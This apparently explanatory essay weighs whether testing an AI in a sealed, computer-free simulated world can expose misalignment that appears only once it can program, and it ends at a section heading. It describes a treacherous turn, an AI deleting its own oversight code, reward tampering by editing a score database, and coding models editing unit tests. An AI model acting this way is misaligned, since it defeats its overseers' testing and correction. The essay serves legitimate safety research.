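# Whether testing an AI in a sealed world without computers can reveal alignment failures that appear only once it can program

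## The proposal to test an AI in a world without computers

A sealed environment is a simulated world in which developers would raise an artificial intelligence and watch how it behaves, while keeping from it all information about the real world. Its proponents call it a simbox, short for "simulation sandbox". In the versions discussed here, the inhabitants have no computers and live at a roughly medieval level of technology, so an AI raised among them should be unable to work out that it is a program or that people outside are judging it. Proponents argue that if the AI treats others well under those conditions, its good behaviour cannot be an act for the testers.

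Critics answer that the real world has computers, so an AI that leaves the simulation will sooner or later learn to program. It could then write and run code that affects other systems or the AI itself. Its behavior in a world where nobody can program may be poor evidence of its behavior afterwards. Nobody has published a study that runs the whole test, so the evidence comes from experiments on single steps.

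### Alignment and distribution shift

An AI is aligned to the degree that it acts as the people it serves intend or would accept, and an alignment failure is an act they neither intend nor would accept. *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), by the engineer Jacob Cannell, is the fullest description of a sealed test. It defines alignment more generally, as the degree to which one agent pushes the world in the direction in which other agents would push it if they could. Cannell only sketches the mathematics. Each agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome according to how much the agent wants it, and these functions are treated as vectors. The dot product of two of them is large when both agents want the same outcomes and negative when they want opposite ones. Alignment is then something like a weighted sum of such products, with distant outcomes counting for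 less.

Under this definition, an agent can show its alignment only when its choice affects someone else and the two want different things. A sealed environment serves largely to produce such situations.

Proponents differ on what the test should measure. Cannell would score the agent on altruism. The pseudonymous AlexFromSafeTransition, in *A way to make solving alignment 10.000 times easier* (2023), would start by testing whether it follows orders, accepts corrections to them and asks permission when it should. An altruistic agent might well refuse an order, so the same AI could pass Cannell's test and fail AlexFromSafeTransition's.

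Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested a system and those it meets later. *Context disaster*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, illustrates the problem using two barrels. Random draws from barrel A give statistical guarantees about further draws from A, but not about draws from barrel B. If the barrels resemble each other, the draws from A are still some evidence about B, and how much depends on where the barrels differ. In this proposal, barrel A is the simulated world and barrel B is the real one, and programming is among the largest differences between them.

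Engineers routinely deal with distribution shift. Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, published on Cold Takes, uses car safety as an example where the problem is manageable. Crash tests and drives on quiet roads reveal most faults early, and a fault they miss usually leads to a few accidents and a recall. Karnofsky worries that an AI may start to behave differently just when it becomes able to defeat the people who would otherwise recall it.

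### The treacherous turn

An AI might know that it is being tested. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard account of why this matters in *Superintelligence* (2014). Suppose training gives an AI a goal that its developers did not intend, and the AI is clever enough to see that they will switch it off or change the goal if they notice. Because either would prevent it from achieving that goal, it cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates better as it grows smarter. Once it is too strong for anyone to stop, it pursues its own goal. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. In his scenario, careful developers keep the AI in a sandbox, adjust it until the results could hardly be better, and let it out because of those results.

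Karnofsky's example of a product that passed its tests this way is Volkswagen's diesel cars. The company programmed their engines to turn on emissions controls only during laboratory testing, and the cars gave off up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide on the road. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught Volkswagen by measuring cars under road conditions and working out how the cheating device operated. Neither method is easy to apply to AI, because nobody should give an AI a real opportunity to disempower humanity to see whether it takes it, and people often cannot read an AI's inner workings well enough to find such a device.

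John Danaher, a lecturer in law, objected that the argument resembles sceptical theism, the view that no amount of visible evil counts against the existence of a good God, because God may have reasons that people cannot see. If good behaviour is always compatible with hidden bad intent, then no number of good test results could rule out the treacherous turn. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose answer *Context disaster* quotes, accepted this for one kind of evidence, the short-term results of outward behaviour. If somebody is due to hand you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a transaction that would let a con man steal ten billion from you instead, asking them for five-dollar bills on Tuesday won't settle your doubts. An altruist and a con man would both hand over the bills, so receiving them barely changes the odds. The evidence has to come from somewhere else, such as a record of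 the AI's thoughts that begins before it has learned to hide them.

Testing an AI in a sealed environment still uses its outward behaviour as evidence, but changes what it knows. An AI with bad aims gains from pretending to have good ones only if it believes that somebody with power over it is judging it now and will later lose that power. If it doesn't believe anyone is judging it, good behaviour only hinders its aims, and it can be expected to stop behaving well. AlexFromSafeTransition compares the AI to children in a classroom after the teacher has left.

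Other motives for good behaviour remain, though. *Treacherous Turn*, another Alignment Forum entry, points out that a weak agent may seem to care about others because cooperation and trade are its best way to get what it wants, and that it no longer needs them once it can take things by force. An AI in a simulated village has neighbours who can refuse to trade with it or band together against it, so it has reason to be polite to them even if it doesn't suspect that hidden judges are watching. A sealed test therefore has to reach a stage at which the AI is stronger than everyone else in its world, and both proposals include one.

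### Cannell's sealed world

Cannell proposed an early version in *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* (2010), posted on the online forum LessWrong. A community of AIs would grow up in a virtual universe believing, rationally given what they could observe, that they were human. They would not try to escape, because in their world the idea of an outside would look like superstition. The operators could pause and rewind the simulation and listen to any inhabitant's inner monologue. Cannell did not yet ban computers. The simulated world could be a copy of ours with weaker computers or more powerful brains, and some communities might do computer research for the operators' benefit.

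Most commenters were unpersuaded. One proposed judging any such scheme by whether a group of ten-year-olds could pull off the equivalent ruse on a brilliant adult manipulator. Cannell replied that an AI that knows about its keepers poses a different problem from one that doesn't know they exist, particularly if information enters its world only once, while the operators are building it. Another commenter thought the inhabitants would notice where the simulation took shortcuts with its physics. Cannell answered that eyes that had developed inside the simulation would be tuned to its patterns.

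In the 2022 design, agents spend their whole lives in low-technology worlds, usually fantasy settings in which magic stands in for technology. In most cases, only a score leaves the world when an agent dies. The agents lack words such as "computation" and "simulation" that could lead them to suspect their world is simulated. Cannell argues that this makes them less able than we are to guess their situation, because people who live among computers can at least imagine simpler worlds inside them. Someone who grew up in a cartoon would find our reality as hard to accept as we would find a world with four dimensions of space.

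Ignorance is also the main safeguard against escape. Put a von Neumann or an Einstein in a village around 400 BCE, Cannell writes, and at best you get a Pythagoras or a Plato, and more probably a farmer. On this view what makes a powerful mind dangerous is the library behind it, so developers can test a design for a mind that would be unsafe if they trained it on the internet. (It is the design that the simbox evaluates, more than any single agent.)

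Randomly chosen panels of human observers would watch the agents and score their alignment, and narrower AI programs would learn to predict the human scores so that more cases could be judged. The agents would never receive the scores. This matters whatever the agents believe, because a system trained on its judges' ratings can learn to please the judges. The observers could also search the agents' memories and thoughts. Cannell expects the scores to fluctuate as an agent develops. His agents start with a selfish drive to gain control over their own future, because they would not learn much without one, and are supposed to become altruistic by the end of their development. A low score early on would therefore not show that the adult agent will be misaligned, and many evaluations would be necessary.

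The last evaluation comes when one agent has won and acquired some final, powerful magic. It can sacrifice its own life to bring all the other agents back to life and give them lasting power, or it can keep permanent power over the world and leave them dead. Cannell regards this as a stand-in for the decision we most care about, whether a future AI would empower humanity at great sacrifice to itself. He would also have the operators copy the other agents, living and dead, out of several simulated worlds and let them choose which world to be resurrected into, so that the agents who lived under a winner can judge it.

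Cannell worries more about religion than about breakouts. An agent that expects a god to reward kindness after death has a selfish reason to be kind, and its judges can no longer tell what it would do without that belief. Because human societies have repeatedly come to believe in divine judgement, Cannell thinks the writers of a simulated world would have to design its beliefs carefully, leaving judgement out or tying it to rules unrelated to altruism. AlexFromSafeTransition shares this worry and adds that an AI that behaved well out of faith might lose that faith after release. The post includes a draft scripture for the simulated world, in which a creator with no interest in its creatures' morals says that it never intervenes, offers no afterlife, and checks on them about once every 500 years.

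Cannell thinks the simplest useful simbox would be a text adventure run by a language model, in which the agents type commands and read what happens to them. Something like Minecraft would come next, and photorealistic worlds much later.

### Concealed and latent failures

A test can miss an alignment failure for two reasons. A concealed failure is a bad disposition that the AI hides because it suspects it is being tested. A latent failure doesn't appear because the test lacks the means, knowledge or cause that would bring it out. Bostrom's treacherous turn, as most people use the phrase, is a concealed failure.

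*Context disaster* gives a standard example of the latent kind. Programmers give an AI the goal of producing smiles. While it is weak, the best way it can find to do this is to make people happy, and every test goes well. Later, it becomes more intelligent, masters molecular engineering, and finds that it can produce far more smiles by covering everything in microscopic smiling faces. Its goal has stayed the same throughout, and it never lied to anyone. According to the explainer *What is a "treacherous turn"?*, Bostrom's book also allows for turns without pretence. For example, an AI with the task of making people happy may improve their lives for years, until it is able to stimulate their brains directly.

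The entry describes both kinds of failure in the same notation. V measures how good an outcome is by human values, with zero as the value of never having run the AI, and U measures how well an outcome meets the AI's goals. At any time, the AI follows the policy with the highest expected U among those it can think of and carry out.

- In the latent case, the best policy for U during the test leads to an outcome with V above zero. Afterwards the range of policies widens, and the one that is now best for U leads to an outcome with V below zero. U is the same throughout.
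- In the concealed case, the AI already expects during the test that its policy will end with V below zero, while the people watching it expect the same policy to end above zero.

Hiding the test is supposed to close the gap between what the AI expects and what its testers expect, but only the concealed case depends on that gap. An AI that sees nobody to fool will pursue U openly, where the judges can see it. A sealed environment does not help with the maker of smiles, because that AI was never hiding anything. It may even make matters worse. The designers remove computers so that the AI cannot guess where it is, but this also prevents the judges from testing for any harmful policy that requires code.

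### The exchange of June 2023

AlexFromSafeTransition published the call for a large simbox on LessWrong on 21 June 2023, at first without knowing of Cannell's post, and adopted the word "simbox" after a commenter pointed it out. Cannell imagined many competing simulations, but AlexFromSafeTransition proposes a few very large open-source projects, perhaps three, and says spending billions of dollars on them would not be strange. The plan rules out computers, programming and any mention of AI inside the simulation. AlexFromSafeTransition argues that an AI that knows about computers may think of the idea that its world is a simulation. An AI that knows nothing of programming is also less likely to hack its way out or to think about recursive self-improvement, in which each version of an AI designs a more capable next one. The operators would also watch for sudden jumps in the computation the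 simulation needs, in case an inhabitant had built a computer anyway, for instance out of flowing water.

The post lists seven ways in which the plan could go wrong. The fifth is distribution shift, a big part of which would be the AI's exposure to programming and computers on release. AlexFromSafeTransition predicts that an AI that had come to want to obey inside the simbox would cope with this change, and would not recursively improve itself if people outside told it not to.

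A commenter asked whether an AI in a world without programming could modify itself, how limited its self-improvement would be, and whether it would keep learning after its release. If it would, the commenter wrote, "our testing does not seem to tell us much" about how the system will behave once programming becomes available. Another participant suggested that the simulated world could have programming without computers, as a system of magic, and pointed to Cannell's post and Greg Egan's short story *Crystal Nights*.

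AlexFromSafeTransition preferred to leave such magic out at first, since it might lead the AI to suspect that it was inside a computer. If the AI failed the test without programming, that would show that the alignment technique does not work. If it passed, the testers could consider a second run with programming. Each run might cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which Nathan Helm-Burger, another participant in the thread, called a weakness of the plan.

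AlexFromSafeTransition's personal estimate was that an AI that is always aligned in the simulation has probably learned the general rule of doing what people want, in which case being able to program changes nothing. Similarly, an AI that does what people want in all of a million very different situations inside the simulation will probably do so outside it. The author conceded that this could be wrong, but claimed that the test would at least filter out approaches that fail even without programming.

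The smaller claim is hard to dispute. If a training method produces an agent that murders its neighbours as soon as it is the strongest person in the village, an agent trained the same way should not be given access to the internet. Some failures might be due to oddities of the simulated world, and the test would then reject a sound method, but that is less harmful than accepting a dangerous one.

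Running many trials in the simbox is not enough to support the estimate. "Do what people want" is one of many rules that an AI could learn there, and some of the others agree with it in every situation possible in a world without code. Even a million trials cannot distinguish two rules if none of the trials includes a situation where they differ. The forecast about self-improvement is open to the same doubt, because it assumes that the AI still follows instructions after release, which is what the commenter was asking about.

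The commenter did not say how programming would change an AI's behaviour, but it could do so in four ways. First, it could give the AI the means to act on an aim that was harmless in the village. Second, an AI that understands programs may realise that it is one and that its old world was a test, which would give it a reason to feign good behaviour that it lacked in the sealed environment. Third, learning to program is new training, which may alter the dispositions that the judges approved. Fourth, the AI could rewrite itself or build a successor. *Context disaster* describes an AI whose programmers have installed code that detects a certain class of bad thoughts, suspends the AI and lets the programmers edit its goals. The code works in every test, but a more advanced version of the AI later reflects on what the code is for, sees that it can only get in the way of the AI's current goals,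 and deletes it.

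## What a clean record in the sealed world proves

If a sealed test finds no alignment failures, how much the operators can conclude depends partly on the number of trials, but much more on how closely the trials resemble the situations the AI will face after release.

### A million trials without a failure

Surgeons face a similar problem when an operation has not yet harmed anyone. If none of n patients has had a complication, the true complication rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this formula, which they credit to Hanley, to doctors who read reports of zero complications. Statisticians call it the rule of three, and it works for n above 30. If each trial has a failure rate of p, the chance that n independent trials all go well is (1 − p)^n. This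 chance falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. A higher failure rate would make a clean record even less likely.

If an AI has no failures in a million trials, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 in a million. This holds only if the trials are independent and come from the same distribution as the later decisions.

Each agent is only one independent trial of the method that produced it, however many decisions it makes. Suppose the operators raise 100 agents and watch each make 10,000 decisions. In estimating how often their method produces a bad agent, n is 100, not 1,000,000, so the upper limit on that rate is 3%.

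The other condition is worse for a sealed test. Let 1% of the AI's decisions after release involve programming, and let the other 99% resemble the sealed world perfectly. If p is the failure rate in ordinary decisions and q is the failure rate in decisions that involve programming, the overall rate is

0.99p + 0.01q.

The million trials put an upper limit of 3 in a million on p but no limit on q, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If q is 1, the overall failure rate is just over 1%, more than 3,000 times the limit that the rule of three seemed to give. An AI making 10,000 decisions a day would then fail about 100 times a day. A billion clean trials would lower the limit on p but still put no limit on q.

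Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, turned this observation into a theorem. It compares a safe model with an unsafe one whose outputs are identical except on certain trigger inputs. A trigger comes up with probability at most ε in testing and at least δ after deployment, and L is the difference in average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, between trigger inputs and the rest. A tester draws m random test inputs, looks only at the outputs and estimates how risky the model will be in deployment. Whatever method the tester uses, the average error in the worse of the two cases is at least

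(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

The factor (1 − ε)^m is the chance that m trials include no trigger when each trial has probability ε of containing one. If one test input in a thousand is a trigger, 2,996 trials give a 95% chance of hitting at least one. In a world without computers, ε is zero for any trigger that requires programming, so the factor stays at 1 however many trials the tester runs. With δ at 1% and L at 1, the risk is either zero or 1%, and the tester has no evidence about which. If the two are equally likely, any estimate between them will be off by half a percentage point on average. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow, sold to someone who lives where it snows all the time.

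This is a worst-case result because it assumes that the unsafe model behaves exactly like the safe one except when triggered. A real AI that would misuse code might also misbehave in the sealed world, for example by bullying its neighbours. The theorem doesn't settle whether such bad dispositions tend to occur together, which is an empirical question.

Cannell's observers would have one advantage over Srivastava's tester: they could search the agents' memories and thoughts. Srivastava finds that inspecting a model's internals can get around the barrier. But the guarantee for this method requires samples of the inputs the model will meet in deployment, which here include programming tasks.

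### The domain-adaptation bound

Learning theorists study the same gap as domain adaptation, which means training a classifier in a source domain, where examples are plentiful, for use in a different target domain. A company might train a spam filter on the mail of its current users, for instance, and then give it to a new one. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly this can go. In their model a domain consists of a distribution of inputs and a function that gives the right answer for each input. The learner picks a rule h from a class H of possible rules. Leaving out a correction that shrinks as samples grow, their bound is

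target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ.

- The source error is the probability that h gives the wrong answer on an input from the source domain, and the target error is the same probability in the target domain.
- The divergence, d, measures how differently two rules can compare in the two domains. Take any pair of rules in H and subtract how often they disagree in one domain from how often they disagree in the other. The largest gap that any pair produces is ½d.
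- The last term, λ, belongs to the best joint rule, the one in H whose source error and target error have the smallest sum. That sum is λ.

The proof compares h with the best joint rule. In the target domain, h can be wrong only where the best joint rule is wrong or where the two rules disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most ½d higher than in the source domain, where they disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Adding the rates gives the bound.

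The theorem covers yes-or-no classification. One can apply it to an agent by treating each choice as a judgment about whether an action is acceptable. This is only approximate, because an agent's choices also change which situations it meets next.

Take the earlier example, in which 1% of later decisions involve programming and nothing else differs. If H contains two rules that agree about everything in the village and disagree about every use of code, they never disagree in the source domain and disagree 1% of the time in the target domain. Half the divergence is then 1%, and the bound comes to 0.0003% + 1% + λ. This is the answer from the rule of three with λ on top. In practice, a real office and a simulated medieval village would differ in almost everything. Half the divergence could then approach its maximum of 1, and a guarantee that the AI will fail no more than 100% of the time is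 no help to anyone. (An empty bound doesn't predict failure, of course. It only means that this kind of reasoning cannot rule failure out.)

The operators could estimate d without knowing how an AI ought to behave, because estimating it requires only unlabelled samples from both domains. They live in the real world, so they can collect descriptions of programming tasks. Ben-David and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence.

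Data from the sealed world cannot bound λ, because λ includes an error in the target domain, and counting errors there requires the right answers there. The same sealed world and the same programming tasks are compatible with two cases. In the first, some rule in H, the set of rules the AI could have learned, fits both the sealed world and what people would accept from an AI that can program, so λ is zero. In the second, no rule in H fits both, and λ is large. Every observation from the sealed world is the same in both cases, so no calculation on those observations can tell them apart. Ben-David and colleagues assume that some rule does well in both domains.

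The assumption is plausible for decent behaviour. People who treat others well generally still do after they learn to program, so at least one rule seems to work in both domains. But a small λ shows only that the class contains a good rule. The AI may have learned a different rule that produces the same clean record, and the divergence term accounts for this possibility.

### Updating on a pass

A bound describes the worst case, but someone deciding whether to release an AI would rather have a probability. Suppose the AI has one of three dispositions. A generally aligned AI behaves well whether or not it can program. A conditionally aligned AI behaves well only while it cannot program. An openly misaligned AI behaves badly even in the sealed world, because it doesn't know anyone is judging it. Suppose also that the prior probabilities of these dispositions are 50%, 30% and 20%, and that their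 chances of passing the test are 100%, 100% and 5%. These numbers are invented for illustration.

Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the chance of passing, which gives 0.50, 0.30 and 0.01, and then divides each product by their total, 0.81. The calculation for a failure is the same, but uses the chances of failing.

| Disposition | Before the test | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
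| Generally aligned | 50% | 61.7% | 0% |
| Conditionally aligned | 30% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Openly misaligned | 20% | 1.2% | 100% |

The pass nearly rules out open misalignment, because an AI in the sealed world doesn't know about its judges and so has no reason to hide its aims. If a misaligned AI did know about them, it would hide its aims and might pass nine times in ten. A pass would then still leave an 18% chance that the AI was misaligned.

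A pass leaves the odds of general to conditional alignment at 5 to 3, because an AI with either disposition was certain to pass. Repeating the test does not change these odds. A second independent pass lowers the probability of open misalignment to below 0.1% and raises that of general alignment to 62.5%, where it stays however many more times the AI passes.

A failure is far more informative than a pass. The table overstates this by making a failure conclusive, since a well-disposed agent might fail because of some oddity of the simulated world. If both kinds of aligned agent fail 2% of the time for such reasons, a failure raises the probability of open misalignment from 20% to 92% and lowers the probability of general alignment from 50% to about 5%. A pass raises the probability of general alignment only to 62%. The sealed test is therefore a much better way to reject a training method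 than to approve one, as AlexFromSafeTransition partly conceded by calling it a filter.

Different priors would give different percentages, but passing the test would still leave the odds between general and conditional alignment unchanged. Passes would shift those odds only if conditionally aligned agents sometimes failed the test. If they passed only 90% of the time and generally aligned agents always passed, 20 independent passes would raise the odds in favor of general alignment from 5:3 to about 14:1. Changing the sealed world to give conditionally aligned agents even an occasional chance to misbehave would therefore do more to distinguish the two than any number of repeats of a test they are sure to pass.

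### Rules that agree in training

Conditional alignment matters in practice because training often doesn't produce the rule that its designers had in mind. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on fresh data from the training distribution. Arbitrary details then determine which of these models it returns.

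D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person passes the disease on at a rate β and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, while almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so only this difference can be estimated from the case numbers, not β and D separately. A disease with β = 0.2 per day and D = 10 days starts out growing at 10% a day, and so does one with β = 0.6 per day and D = 2 days. But in the model, the first peaks with about 15% of the population infected at once and the second with about 1.5%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data, they found pairs of parameters that matched the data identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

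Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard neural network for classifying images, that differed only in the random seed, the arbitrary number that fixes a network's starting values and similar details. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary images did little to predict its score on pixelated ones. The lower average shows that the pixelated images were harder, and the wider spread shows that the copies had differed all along in ways the ordinary test could not detect. Agents that grew up in the same village under the same training method, with equally clean records, might likewise behave differently from one another once they learned to program, in which case the good behaviour of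 one would be weak evidence about the rest.

Unlike an image classifier, an agent can fail by staying competent but pursuing the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations, using small neural networks that learned simple video games by reinforcement learning. In this method, a program scores an agent's actions and makes high-scoring ones more likely.

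In CoinRun, the best-known of these games, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and nothing else is worth any. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. The researchers then put it in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same score as going for the coin in every training level.

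A program generated the training levels, varying their layout and difficulty to stop agents from memorising their moves. *CoinRun* (2023), a later experiment on the same game, trained a standard agent on 100,000 such levels, and the agent again learned the wrong goal. The coin was always on the right, so the levels never varied in the one feature that separated the two goals. This is a problem for the view that good behaviour in a million very different situations will carry over to the real world.

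When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more often in the test, and more randomisation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and tried a different remedy. Agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level then collected coins anywhere.

Another of Langosco and colleagues' games is closer to the worry about programming. The agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening chests earned points. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected keys it could never use before opening the remaining chests. Because keys were scarce in training, it had learned to pursue them as a goal, and this mistake showed only when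 keys were plentiful.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both in every variant the agent trains on. The paper proves that training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues the unintended goal elsewhere. The proof does not show how often this will happen.

Revealing situations in 2% of training levels were enough in CoinRun, but Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that some games need more. They built three small maze games, each with an intended goal and a proxy, meaning a different goal that usually calls for the same behaviour. They then varied the share of training levels in which the two goals called for different behaviour. In two of the games, standard training kept producing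 the wrong goal until that share reached about 10%. In the third, about 1% was enough.

They also tried a method in which an adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is greatest. Regret is the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. A mouse that has learned to run to the corner where the cheese usually lies has no regret when the cheese is there, but a lot when it is somewhere else. The adversary therefore keeps choosing levels with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to look for cheese. In this game, the mouse learned the right goal under every version of the method when only 1% of the levels were revealing.

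When there were no revealing levels to start with, the adversary succeeded only if the researchers let it edit levels in ways that could create them. In a world without computers, the rules forbid any edit that would introduce programming. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that their approach may need different assumptions if no situation available before deployment can tell the goals apart. The sealed test is in that position whenever the difference between the goals lies in the use of code.

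The second agent in *CoinRun* learned to go for the coin, which was the right goal, even though its original training included no revealing levels. It used a method called ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation") to keep learning in the new levels without any information about rewards there. But it had to see those levels, and an AI in a sealed environment cannot see the corresponding situations until the test is over.

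### The argument from simplicity

Proponents can reply that the example with the three dispositions gave conditional alignment too high a prior probability. The rule "Do what people want until you can program, and then do something else" is longer than "Do what people want", and nothing in the village would have taught an AI the second half. If training favours simple rules, general alignment should have a much higher prior than conditional alignment.

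A preference for simpler rules would change the answer a great deal. It can be expressed by halving a rule's prior probability for every extra bit needed to write the rule down. An exception that takes ten bits then makes a rule about a thousand times less likely. If we divide the 80% that the two kinds of aligned AI shared in that proportion, a pass leaves general alignment at almost 99%. The test itself still only removes open misalignment, and the rest of the confidence comes from the assumption about simplicity.

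Some evidence suggests that good behavior in the sealed world would carry over to programming. The CoinRun agents in *Goal Misgeneralization* had never seen a coin outside the last fifth of a level, yet they learned to collect coins anywhere in it. Collecting coins only in the last fifth and running right everywhere else would also have fitted their training perfectly. A little variation of the right kind in training was enough to rule out "go right" as the general rule.

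The maze experiments of Langosco and colleagues had less encouraging results. They trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right-hand corner, then trained others with the cheese placed anywhere in a larger region around that corner. These mice still relied on location unless the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner and they lost points as a result.

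A larger difficulty is that a conditionally aligned AI may be following a simple rule that contains no exception. The CoinRun agent's rule was to go right, with no clause about what to do when the coin moved. This was arguably simpler than the intended rule, since it did not require the agent to recognise a coin. Langosco and colleagues expect this to be common, because proxies tend to rely on simpler features than the goals they stand in for, or to pay off more often, which makes them easier to learn. They give the example of human evolution, in which selection for having descendants produced creatures that care more about food and love. An AI in a village might similarly learn to keep the people around it content, or to avoid doing anything they complain about. Both rules are short and general, and an AI following either would be judged well by people who notice what their neighbours do.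 But neither rule would do much to constrain a program the AI runs unseen on somebody else's machine. If such rules are simpler than "do what people want", simplicity counts against general alignment.

It is also not obvious which rules a neural network finds simple. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar but larger experiment and found that shape generally mattered more than colour. Someone who had seen only the training mazes would have had trouble predicting either result from a general preference for simple rules.

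Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze. Twelve trained on one goal, and the other 96 trained on one goal and then another. The researchers then offered every agent a choice between two objects in each of 276 pairings, which included shapes and a colour that no agent had trained on. They gave each object a score for each agent, and on pairings not used to calculate the scores, the scores predicted which object an agent would reach more often in about 90% of cases. The training had not rewarded consistent preferences between objects. Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. An agent taken out of its training world may therefore have stable preferences that its training never tested.

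These are tiny networks in toy mazes, and defenders of the simplicity argument can fairly say that none of them had any notion of what its designers wanted. An AI that had grown up among people and read their books would have such a notion, so it could at least learn the intended rule. But it would also understand being liked and staying out of trouble, and it could learn a rule based on one of those instead. We would still have to work out from the village record which rule it had learned. Conditional dispositions also occur in much larger systems. Fine-tuned language models have shown conditional misalignment, in which a model behaves badly only when a prompt resembles the context in which it learned the bad behaviour.

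A prior that favoured general alignment would be easier to defend if it rested on measurements of how a given kind of training generalises. Brown and Young offer a small example of how to get them. Their method, latent policy gradients, represents an agent's goals by ten numbers, as many as there were shapes and colours in the experiment, and simulates how training changes them. After they fitted the method to agents trained in one stage, it successfully predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. So far it has worked on one type of network in one kind of maze. To fit it, they had to watch agents make choices outside their training. For programming, that would mean watching some AIs from the village after they had learned to program.

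## New means: when code gives an existing disposition something to act with

Programming can change an AI's behaviour without changing its aims, as mastering molecular engineering did for the smile-making AI. To study this, researchers took models that already knew about code and either gave them the means to act on that knowledge or withheld those means. This helps separate the effect of means from the effect of knowledge. A real release from a sealed environment would change both at once.

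### A score that the AI cannot edit

Suppose a village council keeps a tally of everyone's good deeds on the wall of a locked tower. One AI wants its tally to be as high as possible. It doesn't care about the villagers, but the only way to earn a mark is to help one of them, so it carries water and mends roofs all day. It earns ten marks a day, or 3,650 a year, and the human observers rate it highly. An AI that did care about the villagers might do the same things.

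After the test, the developers put the AI to work in a company that records its performance as a number in a database. Honest work still earns ten points a day. But the AI learns to program and finds that it could write 1,000,000 into the database. If anybody notices, the company will reset the AI's score to zero. If the chance of that is p, the edit is worth (1 − p) × 1,000,000 points on average, compared with 3,650 for a year of honest work. Editing is the better policy unless p is above about 99.6%. The AI already wanted a high score in the village, where helping people was the best way to get one.

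The example depends on the locked tower. If the council kept its tally in an unlocked room, the AI might forge an entry, and the judges would learn what it wanted. Forgery, theft and bribery are all possible without computers, so a sealed test can include many such temptations. But they reveal a disposition only if the AI expects to gain by giving in. Villagers remember who mended the roof, so they could recognize a false entry. If they would catch a forger 99.9% of the time, even a forged entry of a million marks would be worth only 1,000 on average. The AI would leave the book alone, and the judges might take it for honest.

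*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses when an agent has a reason to interfere with the process that scores it. The agent could alter the function that computes the score or the information that function receives, and the paper describes design principles that remove the reason to do either. In a village that gives no access to the function or its inputs, an agent designed on these principles and one that wasn't could produce the same record of behaviour.

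An agent that never had a chance to tamper with its score may still have learned to value the score and not the tasks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) accepts that an AI would presumably get no such chance during training, but argues that it may think about the possibility later and come to see its past rewards as the output of a particular mechanism. It compares the AI to a bear whose trainer rewards it with fish, where the mechanism is the trainer handing over the fish. We can't tell from the bear's performance whether it would still do tricks if it could reach the bucket of fish.

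### Locked, readable and editable tests

An experiment on coding agents resembles the locked tower. Programmers often check code with unit tests, short programs that compare the code's output with the expected output. An AI can pass these tests by writing correct code or, if it has access to the test files, by changing the expected output.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for coding tasks to contradict the written specification or each other, so that a model could pass only by cheating. The instructions told the models to put the specification first, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a faulty test. Zhong and colleagues ran eight models on 349 tasks based on repairs to real software. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in which one expected value was wrong and 54% of those in which the tests contradicted each other.

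They then varied the models' access to the tests. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero. Making the tests read-only stopped models from cheating by editing them, which helped most with models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 that cheated mainly this way. Models could still cheat in other ways, such as writing code that recognises a particular test and returns the expected answer. Someone who had seen these models work only with hidden tests would have seen almost no successful cheating.

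Access alone did not determine whether the models cheated. On a set of programming puzzles with contradictory tests, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On the software repairs, letting it hand a faulty task to a human cut its rate from 54% to 9%, though the same option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. An AI that gains new means may therefore leave them unused if it has clear instructions and an honest alternative. Its developers could not tell from the village record how much it needed either one.

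### Refusing in words and acting through tools

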